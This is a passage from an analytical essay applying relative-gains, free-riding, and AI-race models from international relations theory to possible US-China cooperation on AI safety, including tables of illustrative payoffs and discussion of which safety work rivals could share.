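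In Rousseau's results, some people used a mixed strategy, comparing gains when there was something to win but looking only at their own result when there was something to lose. If officials think the same way, they might compare gains less when negotiating to prevent a disaster than when negotiating how to share the profits of AI. That would support the common-threat hypothesis for a reason Grieco did not consider. How an agreement is presented would also matter, since many AI agreements involve both a danger to avoid and an advantage to divide.

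Diana Mutz and Eunji Kim found a harsher attitude in a survey experiment on Americans' views of trade, published in 2017. They varied whether a trade policy would help or hurt Americans and people in the partner country. Respondents generally put American gains ahead of foreign ones. Some, particularly those who saw strong competition between countries, preferred a policy that helped the United States and hurt its partner to one that helped both. The formula predicts this choice when k is high, but these respondents wanted to get further ahead, which a defensive positionalist does not need to do.

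None of this shows directly what governments do. Grieco thought that states compare gains because nobody protects them, whereas a player in a laboratory has no reason to fear for his life and may compare gains just because he enjoys winning. Public attitudes could still matter, because a leader who signs an agreement may have to defend it to voters who dislike the other country doing well.

### What refusing an agreement would cost

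Grieco wrote in 1988 that a state will decline, leave or sharply limit an arrangement if it believes its partners are gaining more, even if its own gains are large. Lieshout, a Dutch political scientist, accepted most of Grieco's realist assumptions but thought his conclusions were too gloomy. He argued that a state's decision depends on what would happen without the arrangement. A state will join an alliance against a common enemy that would otherwise destroy it, even if it hates that its ally will gain far more. A state that would gain more than its partner will still refuse an arrangement if it is better off without it.

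This objection is convincing against the rule as Grieco first stated it. It is weaker against the formula if V and W measure gains compared with having no agreement, because survival then counts as part of V, as in the argument from total loss. But Lieshout's example still shows that a common enemy can bring about cooperation without lowering k. The state resents its partner's gain as much as before, but signs because the alternative is worse.

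If a shared danger lowered k itself, rivals should worry less about each other's gains even outside the agreement. If it only made refusing to cooperate more harmful to them, they should cooperate against the danger and keep competing over everything else. The Shenzhen promise and the chip limits that preceded it look more like the second pattern. But they are only one case, and the promise may have required so little of both sides that a common fear isn't needed to explain it.

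Lieshout also found that Grieco's rule and formula contradict each other. In his example, a state expects 25 units from an agreement and its partner expects 60. Under the rule, the state refuses because it would gain 35 less than its partner. But if k is 0.7, the formula gives 25 − (0.7 × 35) = 0.5, so the state accepts. The 1990 book had already softened the rule so that a state refuses only if gaps "substantially favor partners". This removes most of the contradiction but leaves open how large a gap has to be.

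Lieshout's own version gives a weight λ (lambda), between 0 and 1, to a state's own gain and the remaining weight to the difference between its gain and its partner's. In simplified form:

value = λV + (1 − λ)(V − W)

Dividing by λ gives Grieco's formula, with k equal to (1 − λ)/λ. Equal weights therefore give a k of 1, and a λ of one third gives a k of 2. The main disagreement is about what determines the weight. Lieshout argues that states mind gaps most when they are close to each other in power, and also when they are close geographically or politically. A much stronger state can tolerate a small improvement in a weak partner's position, and the weak partner is reluctant to provoke it. Even a small gain can look threatening between near-equals. That is discouraging for the United States and China, the two leading powers in AI, although the geographical distance between them should help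 a little.

### Whether k explains anything

A more basic complaint is that nobody can observe k. If two states sign an unequal agreement, an analyst can conclude that k was low, and if they refuse to sign, the analyst can conclude that it was high. Used like that, the formula fits every outcome, so it can't predict any of them. Keohane and Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, make a related charge against John Mearsheimer, another realist, arguing that realists begin with sweeping claims and, when the facts don't fit, retreat to "post hoc and ad hoc qualifications" about geography, history or domestic politics. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* adds that realists are unclear about what turning an absolute gain into a relative one would look like in practice, or why it must always happen.

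Grieco's list of conditions is a partial answer. Before a negotiation begins, an analyst can check whether the partner is an ally, whether the subject is security and which state is in decline, and then predict whether k will be high or low. But the list does not include how much each condition counts. For the United States and the EC in 1980, nearly all the conditions implied a low k, and when the EC resisted anyway, Grieco explained it by what the EC thought about the gaps in particular codes. A stricter test would have measured the expected gaps first and then predicted which codes would fail. For AI, the list supports the prediction that Washington will share an emergency procedure with Beijing more readily than a training method, but an analyst cannot use it to determine how large a common danger would have to be before Washington shared both.

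Other theorists tried to explain when the gap matters instead of taking k as given. Duncan Snidal, in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991), argued that this depends heavily on the number of states involved. Robert Powell, in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991), argued that it depends on the circumstances states face rather than on their preferences. By 1995 Keohane and Martin thought the main lesson of the dispute was that relative gains matter under some conditions and not others, and that it was a waste of time to keep arguing about whether they matter at all.

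### Whether institutions can deal with unequal gains

Keohane and Martin also argue that institutions are useful for more than preventing cheating. States often have several agreements to choose from that are all better than none, but disagree about which to adopt because each divides the benefits differently. An institution can make one of these agreements the obvious choice. It can also publish information about who is gaining what, such as the military spending of an alliance's members, to reassure states that their gains will be roughly even over time.

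Grieco's book comes closer to this position than his 1988 article might suggest. According to Knowt's summary, it advises governments to design institutions that keep gaps within limits, give states that are losing ground a way to complain, and include escape clauses so that a state can join knowing it can leave if the balance turns against it. Side payments can also narrow a gap. An institutionalist could accept all of that, though escape clauses that make it easier for a worried state to join an agreement also make it easier for its partner to leave.

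The remaining disagreement is over whether information will calm a state that suspects its partner of gaining more, as Keohane and Martin expect. It will if the suspicion is false, but if the partner really is gaining more, an accurate report confirms what the state feared, and a state with a high k may leave an agreement it would have kept in ignorance. The two states also need a common way of measuring gains, a problem Grieco recommends for further research in his book under the name "politics of metrics". Trade negotiators could at least argue about the value of contracts. If American and Chinese laboratories exchanged safety tests, each government would have to estimate how much the other had learned, and its own experts might not agree on the answer.

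## Free-riding as a separate reason for joint action to fail

Two states with no sensitivity to relative gains (k = 0) could still fail to act against a shared danger, because each might prefer to let the other do the work.

The American economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why groups tend to provide too little of a public good. A member who contributes pays the whole cost of his contribution but shares the benefit with everyone else, so he stops contributing sooner than would be best for the group. In a very large group, one member's share of the benefit is usually so small that he contributes nothing, which is why governments collect taxes and trade unions demand compulsory membership. In a small group, a member may benefit enough to pay for some of the good himself, though still too little.

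### Why the largest ally pays the most

*An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) applied this logic to NATO. The European members were closer to the Soviet army than the United States was and less able to defend themselves alone, yet most of them spent a smaller share of their income on defence. Olson and Zeckhauser thought national interest could explain this difference, which some people attributed to a supposed American moral superiority.

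They imagined two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, that face the same enemy. Suppose that a squadron of aircraft costs 11, whoever buys it, and protects both countries. Each extra squadron is worth less than the one before, and Big Atlantis has twice as much to protect. (The numbers are invented.)

| Squadron | Worth to Big Atlantis | Worth to Little Atlantis | Worth to both together |
|---|---|---|---|
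| First | 24 | 12 | 36 |
| Second | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Third | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Fourth | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| Fifth | 8 | 4 | 12 |

On its own, Big Atlantis would buy four squadrons and Little Atlantis would buy one. When they become allies, Big Atlantis still buys four, which gives Little Atlantis protection worth 36 for free. Little Atlantis then buys none, because a fifth squadron would be worth only 4 to it.

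The allies also end up with too little defence. The fifth squadron would be worth 12 to them together, more than it costs, but neither will buy it alone. If Big Atlantis paid two thirds of the price and Little Atlantis one third, both would gain slightly.

In Olson and Zeckhauser's fuller model, a country that gets free protection spends part of what it saves on more defence, so the small ally usually pays something, but less than its proportional share. Big Atlantis can do little to change this by bargaining, because it values the squadrons more than anyone else does and nobody will believe a threat to scrap them.

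### What the NATO figures showed

Olson and Zeckhauser ranked 14 NATO members by the size of their economies in 1964 and by the share of national income they spent on defence. The United States came first in both rankings, spending 9.0%, and Luxembourg came last in both, spending 1.7%. The correlation between the rankings was 0.49 in 1964 and 0.635 in 1960, where 1 means an exact match and 0 means no relationship. Both results were statistically significant, but one country can make a large difference in such a small group. Portugal had the second-smallest economy but the second-highest share, 7.7%, and without it the 1964 correlation would be about 0.73.

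Olson and Zeckhauser expected less free-riding when a contribution also brings a country private benefits. Portugal, for example, was then using its army to suppress an independence movement in Angola, which benefited nobody else in NATO. Olson and Zeckhauser concluded that an alliance can work reasonably well even if its members distrust one another, because each will keep a larger army in case they fall out.

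"An Economic Theory of Alliances" argues that free-riding should be less common when members agree in advance what percentage of any new spending each will pay. NATO paid for its shared pipelines and supply depots this way. In 1960 the United States accounted for about 74% of the members' military budgets but paid only 37% of these shared costs, and smaller members tended to give a larger share of their income toward these costs than larger ones. This is good evidence that the rule for dividing costs matters, but it isn't conclusive, because the facilities were built in continental Europe and the host countries eventually owned them.

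All-out war was another exception. Britain kept up its own effort from 1941 to 1944 even as American forces grew. Grieco made a similar exception for allies facing a clear and immediate threat, so a severe enough emergency might weaken both free-riding and concern about relative gains.

Later research confirmed only part of the theory. Large countries have military interests in more places, so they might spend more even if nobody were free-riding. Neumayer and Plumper (2015), in *Free-riding in alliances*, therefore examined how the smaller NATO allies changed their spending when American or Soviet spending grew between 1956 and 1988. The vast majority were free-riders, but the larger of these free-rode as much as the smallest.

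The theory has less support outside NATO. Josh Alley compared changes in military spending across 204 alliances formed between 1919 and 2007 and found little evidence that members with less economic weight free-ride, according to PoliSciData's *Free-Riding in Alliances?*. Statecraft Lab (2021), the University of Virginia group where Alley worked, suggests that allies may bargain over contributions or that the security they share may be only partly a public good. *Alliances and Collective Goods* (1987) found that the theory could not adequately explain how seven pre-1945 alliances shared their burdens, partly because one ally's forces cannot always replace another's.

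States often leave work to others, but their size does not reliably predict which of them will. NATO no longer fits the simple prediction. ICDS (2026), an Estonian defence institute, reports estimates that Lithuania will spend 5.33% of its national income on defence this year, Estonia 5.11% and Latvia 4.92%. *Lista extinsă a țărilor care ating obiectivele NATO pentru cheltuielile de apărare* (2026), a Știrile ProTV report based on Reuters, puts the American figure at 3.17%. The three Baltic states are small but border Russia. Olson and Zeckhauser allowed for this, since they expected the ally that values defence most to pay the most, and a frightened country may value it more than a larger one that feels safe. American pressure has probably played a part too. NATO's *Defence Investment Update* (2026) reports that core spending by Canada and the European allies rose by nearly 20% in 2025.

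### Two equal states that refuse for different reasons

Free-riding and concern about relative gains can each lead a state to refuse joint action, and the two reasons are easiest to tell apart when the states are equal. Suppose each of two states can take one precaution against a shared AI danger, such as paying for safety research and publishing it. Each precaution is worth 3 to each state, no matter which one takes it. The two examples below differ only in the cost of a precaution.

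| What the states do | If acting costs 4 | If acting costs 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither acts | 0 each | 0 each |
| Only one acts | −1 for the one that acts, 3 for the other | 1 for the one that acts, 3 for the other |
| Both act | 2 each | 4 each |

When acting costs 4, a state that acts alone loses 1. If its rival acts, it gains 3 by staying idle but only 2 by acting too. So neither state acts, even though both would gain by acting together. This failure comes from free-riding and has nothing to do with k, because an agreement for both to act would leave no gap between their gains.

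When acting costs 2, a state that acts alone would gain 1 and its rival would gain 3. If the state counted only its own gain, it would act without waiting for anybody. Under Grieco's formula, however, acting alone is worth 1 − 2k, which is negative once k passes 0.5. Concern about relative gains then leads the state to refuse an action that would make it safer and leave it with a net gain.

The gap of 2 in the second example is the cost, which only one state bears although both receive the same benefit. A state will therefore act alone only if the cost is below 3/(1 + k), which is 3 for a state that ignores its rival's gain and 1.5 for a state with a k of 1. If a technical advance cut the cost from 4 to 2, it would end the free-riding between two states that did not compare gains, but two rivals with a k of 1 would still wait for each other to act.

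An agreement that both will act helps in both examples, because it closes the gap and lets each state benefit from the other's work. It is harder to enforce in the first example, where each state could gain 1 by breaking its promise. In the second, a state that breaks its promise gets 3 instead of 4, so it would cheat only if it valued being ahead enough to outweigh the loss. A purely defensive state, which minds being behind but sees no benefit in being ahead, would keep its promise.

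### How the efforts add up

In these examples the two precautions add up, like the efforts of ten people bailing water out of a boat. The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that efforts can also combine in other ways. If each farmer on a low island maintains his own stretch of the sea wall, the island is only as safe as the worst stretch, so the wall is a weakest-link good. If several people search for a cure for a disease, one success is enough for everyone, so the cure is a best-shot good. If state A puts in 5 units of effort and state B puts in 2, they get 7 units of a good that depends on the sum, 2 of a weakest-link good and 5 of a best-shot good.

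The temptation to free-ride varies with the type of good. B gains nothing by adding a third unit to a best-shot good, because A has already contributed more. But B cannot rely on A's effort for a weakest-link good, since B's own 2 units set the limit for both. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested this with people who chose their contributions in turn. As predicted, they free-rode least on weakest-link goods and most on best-shot goods.

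AI safety includes tasks of all three kinds.

| Task | How the efforts combine | Who is tempted to leave it to others |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety research | Best shot for a breakthrough, sum for routine testing | For a breakthrough, every state except the one most likely to succeed |
| Securing model weights | Weakest link, if several states hold equally dangerous models | Hardly anyone, though nobody wants to do more than the most careless state |
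| Restraint in training | Sum if every risky project adds to the danger, weakest link if one project is enough to cause a disaster | Every state that can train frontier models |

Anyone can use a published breakthrough, so a state with weaker laboratories can wait for a state with stronger ones to make it. Waiting is riskier when two states are about equally capable, because each may expect the other to do the work.

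A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Terrorists who want a dangerous model need to steal only one copy, so excellent security in the United States would not make up for poor security in China, or the reverse. If one country is careless, the other has less reason to spend more on security. Rivalry reduces this problem, because each state already wants to keep its weights from the other, and the same security keeps terrorists out. The weakest-link description also fits less well if one country's models are far more capable than everyone else's, because that country's security then matters most.

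Restraint is the hardest of the three tasks. If the danger grows with the number of risky projects, a state that cancels one alone gives up what that project offered, while every state benefits from the lower risk. If one project is enough to cause a disaster, a state's restraint may achieve nothing unless all the others hold back too, which is closer to the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe. In both cases a state that stops alone may also fall behind its rival, so concern about relative gains adds to the free-riding problem.

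### Is AI safety a public good?

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, March 2025) argues that countries, companies and research institutions may all spend too little on safety because each can benefit from what the others spend. A company has a further reason to underspend, since it pays for its own precautions but cannot capture all of the benefit. The sixteen researchers, several of them from Chinese institutions, think that describing AI safety as a public good could help to justify public investment and cooperation between governments.

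They also apply Hirshleifer's three kinds of good. They treat developing common safety standards as a joint effort that needs broad participation. They see preventing unsafe development as a weakest-link problem that requires basic monitoring wherever companies build or use AI. For breakthroughs, such as ways of proving mathematically that a system will behave as intended, they suggest concentrating resources on a few key problems and then sharing the solutions.

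But they see several problems with the label. If safety is everybody's responsibility, the few companies and states developing the most advanced systems may feel less pressure to act. Companies might invest less in safety research if others expected them to give away the results. Poorer countries might suspect that safety rules would hold back their development.

The most serious problem for rivals is what Blomquist and colleagues call the "safety-capability paradox". Better methods for seeing how a model works, for example, could help engineers both supervise it and build a more powerful one. Some safety work is easier to separate from capabilities, including shutdown mechanisms, incident response plans and tools that detect harmful content. Research on making advanced systems follow human intentions is much harder to separate. A government willing to pay the whole cost of such research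 might still keep it secret for fear of what a rival would do with it. This is a worry about relative gains, which people can overlook when they call the research a public good.

Secrecy also changes the incentive to free-ride. Blomquist and colleagues distinguish safety, which everyone enjoys, from the tools that produce it, which their owners can often withhold. According to de Neufville (2021), in *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, individual and group interests are usually easier to align when people can be kept from using a good and one person's use does not reduce the supply. A state could discourage free-riding by offering its safety tests only to countries that contributed to them. But if a country refused to contribute and went without the tests, its systems might endanger everyone, including the state that withheld the tests.

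### Are two AI powers too few for free-riding to matter?

Free-riding may be less of a problem here, because in Olson's theory it is worst in large groups, and two states, the United States and China, dominate frontier AI. Each would receive a large share of the benefit from its own precautions and would notice if the other stopped contributing. They might form what Olson calls a "privileged group", in which a member gains enough from the good to provide it whatever the others do. Blomquist and colleagues think that great powers might contribute to AI safety in this way while pursuing their own interests, but warn that uncoordinated decisions could also intensify the race.

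The problem remains even when few states are involved. Little Atlantis has only one ally and still contributes nothing, and two equal states are enough for joint action to fail when acting costs 4. A state with a large share of the benefit is certain to act only if that share exceeds the whole cost.

The better argument for the objection is that two states can make their efforts conditional on each other. In the first symmetric example, a state that stops contributing gains 1 in the first round but loses 2 in every later round if its rival then stops too. Olson and Zeckhauser left such reactions out of their basic model. They thought allies could seldom use them, because a country that stopped defending itself to punish a free-rider might lose its independence before the punishment worked. A threat to abandon safety research has the same weakness, since the state making it would be in danger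 too. A threat to resume training is more believable, because the state expects to benefit from carrying it out. Two states could therefore enforce mutual restraint better than shared research, as long as each could see what the other was doing.

Third countries make joint action harder. Blomquist and colleagues warn of "regulatory flight", in which developers move to places with lighter rules. Suppose the United States and China each lose 4 by holding back, and each state's restraint gives both of them a benefit of 3. If enough developers move abroad to reduce that benefit to 2, each state gains 4 and loses 4, so neither is better off under the agreement. The host country gains business and still benefits from whatever safety remains. The two powers may be able to restrict such moves for now, but they would be less able to if frontier development came to need only widely available hardware,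 as Rendall and colleagues expect.

A similar problem arises among firms inside each country, where one laboratory may leave costly safety research to its competitors. A government can remedy this by taxing every firm or imposing the same rules on all of them, but no higher authority can make the United States or China contribute.

Third countries could also reduce the problem. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that countries with advanced AI that are not part of a rivalry could act as "safety entrepreneurs", although they note that the states with the most advanced AI are currently competing with one another. If a neutral country published a useful method, both powers would be spared the expense of developing it, and neither would have to worry that it had funded its rival's gain. But a neutral country can do this only for research, because it cannot secure American or Chinese model weights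 or hold back either country's training.

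## When a rival's gain becomes a threat

If no neutral country can do the work, the two powers have to bargain with each other, and one may refuse because the other would gain more. Duncan Snidal and Robert Powell each published a model in 1991 that describes when this happens.

### Two states or many

Snidal found that comparing gains impedes cooperation between two states but matters much less when there are more. If two states care only about their position relative to each other, anything that puts one ahead puts the other behind by the same amount, so no agreement can please both. If a third state competes with them, the first two can make a deal that improves both their positions against the third.

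In the earlier exchange of safety tests, A gained 2 and B gained 5. Suppose nobody else gains anything, A has a k of 1, and A compares its gain with the average gain of all the other states.

| Number of states | Average gain of the others | Value to A |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 2 − 3 = −1 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.67 | 2 + 0.33 = 2.33 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 + 1 = 3 |

With four or more states, A does better than the average, so it would sign even if it cared about nothing but its position.

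An average gives every other state equal weight in A's worries, but the United States fears China more than it fears Brazil. If A gives B nine tenths of the weight and divides the rest among the other states, the exchange is worth −0.5 to A, however many states there are. Snidal similarly allowed that relative gains may still affect the pattern of cooperation if a few states are much more central than the rest. Mosher (2003) went further in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System*, arguing that the result about the number of states depends on two unstated and inaccurate assumptions.

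Public goods are another difficulty. A project summary on CORDIS, the European Union's database of funded research, claims that Snidal's conclusions are wrong for public goods among many states. The claim comes from the applicant's master's dissertation, but simple arithmetic supports it. In the earlier example, a state that spent 2 on a precaution gained only 1, and the others would gain an average of 3 whether there were two states or fifty. Extra states make A more willing to exchange secret tests with B, but they don't narrow the gap between A and the others if A publishes its safety research for everyone.

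Liberman (1996), in *Trading with the Enemy*, gave another reason why it helps to have more than two great powers. Alliances among several powers shift, so a state is unlikely to make itself safer by trading less with one of them. He also thought that a state should consider how much economic conflict would make a potential enemy more threatening. This second point applies even when there are only two powers, and it is relevant to the American limits on chips, which may slow China's AI development but may also persuade Beijing that Washington is hostile.

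Frontier AI is closer to the two-state case than to Liberman's world of many powers. Other countries have capable laboratories, but the United States and China mostly measure themselves against each other. Snidal's reasoning suggests that the two leaders would find it easier to make deals with each other if a third country came close to the frontier, although the danger from AI itself might grow.

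### How much cooperation is worth

Snidal also found that comparing gains matters much less if the states do not face a prisoner's dilemma to begin with. In Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, for example, each state gets 10 if both show restraint and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and its rival gets nothing. Under Grieco's formula, racing alone is worth 2 + 2k, because the racer is 2 ahead. This exceeds the 10 from mutual restraint only if k is above 4.

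Below that level, each state still prefers to hold back if its rival does, but it needs more trust. It will hold back only if the chance that its rival will too is more than (1 + 2k)/9, which is 1/9 if k is 0, 1/3 if k is 1 and 5/9 if k is 2. Inspections that would satisfy two states indifferent to each other's gains might therefore be too weak for two rivals.

Cooperation is more fragile in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's version of the race. In their table, a state that races alone gets 3, the same as it would get if neither raced, so any k above zero makes racing alone more attractive, though a purely defensive state would still be indifferent. Both sets of numbers are only illustrations. Two states can care quite a lot about each other's gains and still cooperate if mutual restraint is much better for them than racing alone, but a little rivalry is enough to prevent cooperation if restraint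 is hardly any better.

### Gains that can become force

Powell traced the worry about relative gains to states' circumstances, so he did not need to assume that they dislike their partners' gains. His reasoning can be illustrated with two periods. In the first, two states decide whether to cooperate. In the second, either state can use force, and its chance of winning depends partly on what each gained in the first.

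Suppose that A and B each start with 10 units, and that exchanging safety tests would add 2 to A and 5 to B. If they fight, the winner takes everything the two of them have, and each pays for the war whether it wins or loses. Equal states have an even chance of winning, and each unit of lead adds 5 percentage points. Both states want only as much as possible for themselves, so k is zero. (The numbers are invented, and simpler than Powell's mathematics.)

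| After the exchange | If war costs each side 1 | If war costs each side 4 |
|---|---|---|
| B's payoff from keeping the peace | 15 | 15 |
| B's expected payoff from attacking | 16.55 | 13.55 |
| What B does | Attacks | Keeps the peace |
| A's expected payoff | 8.45 | 12 |
| A's payoff without the exchange | 10 | 10 |
| A's decision in the first period | Refuse | Sign |

After the exchange, B is 3 units ahead, so it has a 65% chance of taking all 27 units. Attacking therefore gives B an expected 17.55 units before subtracting its losses from fighting. If those losses are small enough, B attacks, and A can prevent this by refusing the exchange, since neither side would gain from attacking an equal. If the losses are large enough to deter B, its lead does A no harm and A accepts its 2 units.

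Someone who saw only A's decisions might conclude that A's k was high in one case and low in the other, although its preferences never changed. According to *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, Powell argued in 1994 that the two camps had mistaken an effect for a cause, because how much a state worries about gaps depends on its security, including whether attacking is easier than defending. The same essay notes that a game in which one player can eliminate the other is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. A state that does not survive the first round cannot benefit from cooperating over many rounds.

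B's gain is dangerous only if the cost of war is low and the gain improves B's chances of winning by enough. If each unit of lead added only 3 percentage points, B would keep the peace even when the cost of war was 1. Game Theory 101's *The Relative Gains Problem* explains that gains from ordinary trade can also pay for weapons. But converting them takes time, and the other state can arm in response.

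Powell's reasoning is fairly encouraging about the United States and China. Both have nuclear weapons, so a war would harm each of them far more than better safety tests could help it. They should therefore be able to ignore small gaps. AI could change that if it helped one side find and destroy the other's nuclear forces, or disable the networks that command them, because an attack would then look less dangerous to the attacker. Katzke and Futerman warned that the side falling behind might also strike first. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, note that experts disagree about whether such an attack could disable the leader's AI without starting a full-scale war.

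Even if war stays unlikely, a lead can help a state in other disputes. Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, models two states that repeatedly choose how much to arm and whether to attack. Their arms deter attack, but also affect how they settle disagreements. The states can agree to compete less, but only up to a limit Fearon calls the "war constraint". Arming for deterrence also makes the status quo less valuable to a state, which adds to its rival's insecurity. By this reasoning, even if Washington were sure that China would never attack, it could still worry about a Chinese lead in military AI because that lead might win China concessions over trade or territory.

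### Grieco's reply

Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993) continued the dispute in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, an exchange in the journal that had published both models. Each defended a different account of when gaps matter. Grieco complained that Snidal had chosen assumptions that let him avoid the realists' arguments. He thought Powell's model was constructive but left out other important reasons states care about gaps.

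Snidal replied with another proof that relative gains matter less as the number of states grows, and he said this proof did not depend on the assumptions that troubled Grieco. Powell discussed what theorists can learn by varying their assumptions about preferences and constraints. Both presented their work as building on realism and liberalism.

Grieco's complaint about Powell has some merit. A state may fear becoming dependent on its partner, or losing influence in later negotiations, without expecting an attack. Fearon's model deals with part of that concern. His complaint about Snidal matters less for AI, because Snidal's result gives little reassurance about two states even if it holds for many.

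### Whether a lead compounds

In *Current Gains and Future Outcomes* (1996), the political scientist John Matthews argued that states have most reason to worry about a rival gaining more when gains accumulate, so that gaining more now makes it easier to gain more later. A single sale of grain may leave no lasting advantage, but a state that gets ahead in a new industry may learn faster, attract the best engineers and win the next contract.

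A harmless gap can become dangerous if it grows. In the example where each side loses 4 units in a war, B's lead of 3 gives it no reason to attack. If A stays at 12 units, B would gain by attacking once its lead passes about 4.4. Suppose B's faster learning adds 20% to its lead each year, while A's copying removes 10%. The lead then grows by 10% a year and passes 4.4 after about four years. If A's copying removed 30% a year instead, the lead would shrink to about 1.8 after five years and never become a threat. A state that expected its rival's lead to grow might refuse the exchange today, or insist on an agreement that it could leave after two or three years.

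A lead in AI might compound more than a lead in other technologies because AI systems can do some of the work of AI research. A state with better models could use them to build still better ones, while its rival worked with weaker tools. In an early example of this feedback, Google DeepMind reported in May 2025 that its AlphaEvolve system had found a way to run an important calculation in training its Gemini models 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%.

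The difference between those two figures is a reason for caution, because speeding up one part of a project saves at most the time that part takes. If coding takes half of a research project's time and AI makes it instant, the project takes half as long, and better coding cannot shorten it further. The rest may depend on experiments, chips and electricity. Still, AI systems have become much more capable since AlphaEvolve, so a 1% saving in 2025 is a poor guide to the strength of the feedback in late 2026.

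Faster research widens a country's lead only if the leader speeds up by more than its rival can match through copying. If AI speeds up American and Chinese research equally, both countries advance faster and neither pulls ahead. The gap between American and Chinese models over time is therefore better evidence of a growing lead than how fast the leading laboratory is improving.

Ideas in AI have often spread quickly between the United States and China. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* gives the example of Microsoft Research Asia, a laboratory that Bill Gates set up in 1998, where a team published deep residual nets in 2015 and greatly advanced the field. American and Chinese researchers also collaborate more than those of any other pair of countries. This is evidence that one country's lead would not keep growing, but much of it dates from a more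 open period. Laboratories that regard their methods as national secrets will publish less, and a rival that has the right idea may still lack the chips to use it.

The evidence therefore suggests that AI speeds up AI research to some extent, but it does not show that one country will keep pulling further ahead. Governments have to decide before they know whether leads will compound. A government that expects them to will worry about even a small gap, and may refuse an agreement it would have accepted if it expected its rival's lead to fade.

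### Enmity in a race to build AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models how such fears affect safety when teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster.

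What a team wants depends on its enmity, e, which plays a part similar to k.

| Outcome | Payoff to a team |
|---|---|
| It builds the AI safely | 1 |
| Another team builds the AI safely | 1 − e |
| The AI causes a disaster | 0 |

A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose one of two teams leads by 0.2 in capability, and both know it. If the leader chooses safety level s, the other team can win only by choosing a level below s − 0.2. Its payoff would then be slightly less than s − 0.2, compared with (1 − e)s if it let the leader win. Overtaking is worthwhile if s is above 0.2/e, so the leader has to keep its safety at or below that level to avoid being overtaken.

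| Enmity (e) | Leader's safety level | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |

The leader will win, but it still lowers its safety because its rival would otherwise take a bigger risk and overtake it. A larger lead lowers the risk. At an enmity of 0.8, doubling the lead to 0.4 cuts the risk from 75% to 50%. This supports Aschenbrenner's argument for a healthy lead, although it doesn't show how a country could get one without racing.

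Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that information can make the race more dangerous. Suppose that capabilities vary evenly between 0 and 1 and that enmity is 1. If two teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the risk is 50%. If both know everything, the average risk is about 67%, because teams that find out they are close cut their safety sharply. Rival states could therefore do harm by telling each other who is ahead if no agreement on safety follows. Inspections that confirm restraint without ranking the two sides would avoid this problem.

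Adding more teams can also raise the risk. If capability varies from 0 to 2 and no team knows its own, two hostile teams choose full safety, but five choose a safety level of only 0.4. So more competitors can make two states less worried about each other's gains, as Snidal found, while making the race more dangerous.

The model assumes that the first AI settles everything and that teams cannot make binding agreements. If the second team could still catch up, it would have less reason to gamble. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe modelled how rival states choose between speed and safety when they race to build risky technologies. Enmity may be higher between states than between companies, because states have armies and remember past conflicts. With an enmity of 0.9, a state that expects its rival to win safely values that outcome at only 0.1,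 so it would rather win with an AI that had an 80% chance of causing a disaster.

### Which safety work rivals could share

If rivals could share safety work without helping each other build stronger AI, they could reduce the danger without creating the kind of gap that Grieco and Powell describe. Some safety methods don't allow this. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers is one of the most common ways to make it behave, but it also makes the model more useful.

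*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* examines whether cooperation in each of four areas of work would push the whole field towards more dangerous capabilities, help a rival more than oneself, expose secrets, or give the other side a chance to do harm. Its answers are expert judgements, and it does not weigh these risks against the benefits of cooperating.

Verification research is a relatively safe area for rivals to cooperate on. Verification means checking a claim about a system, such as how much computing power its developer used to train it. Confirming a number that the developer already knows is unlikely to make anyone's model better. The Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over one another's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution, is a precedent for limiting what inspectors learn. But inspectors in a data centre might notice how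 its owner protects it, and designing checks for chips could require sensitive knowledge of the hardware. A partner could also hide a flaw in a jointly built verification system and use it later to fake compliance. Developing the system openly and paying people to find flaws would reduce that risk.

Mathematical proofs that a system meets its specification are harder to classify, because they could reveal properties of a model that its developers did not know about and so help improve it. But existing methods are far from able to handle language models or complex AI agents.

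Shared protocols are the other promising area. They are written rules and good practices, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a standard for protecting model weights. They mostly organise existing knowledge, so neither side has to reveal much. The two governments could agree on how secure the weights should be without describing their own defences. The main danger is political, because states and companies often try to write standards that suit them. In Grieco's trade study, the European Community suspected the United States of doing this with technical standards.

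Infrastructure, such as shared software or computers for safety research, is riskier. Software that helps researchers study a model may also help them improve it, and somebody with access to a powerful computer could use it for other purposes or install a backdoor. But a shared system also makes it easier to see what a partner is doing, and some tools are fairly harmless. Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, general platforms for testing AI models, probably do not expose national secrets.

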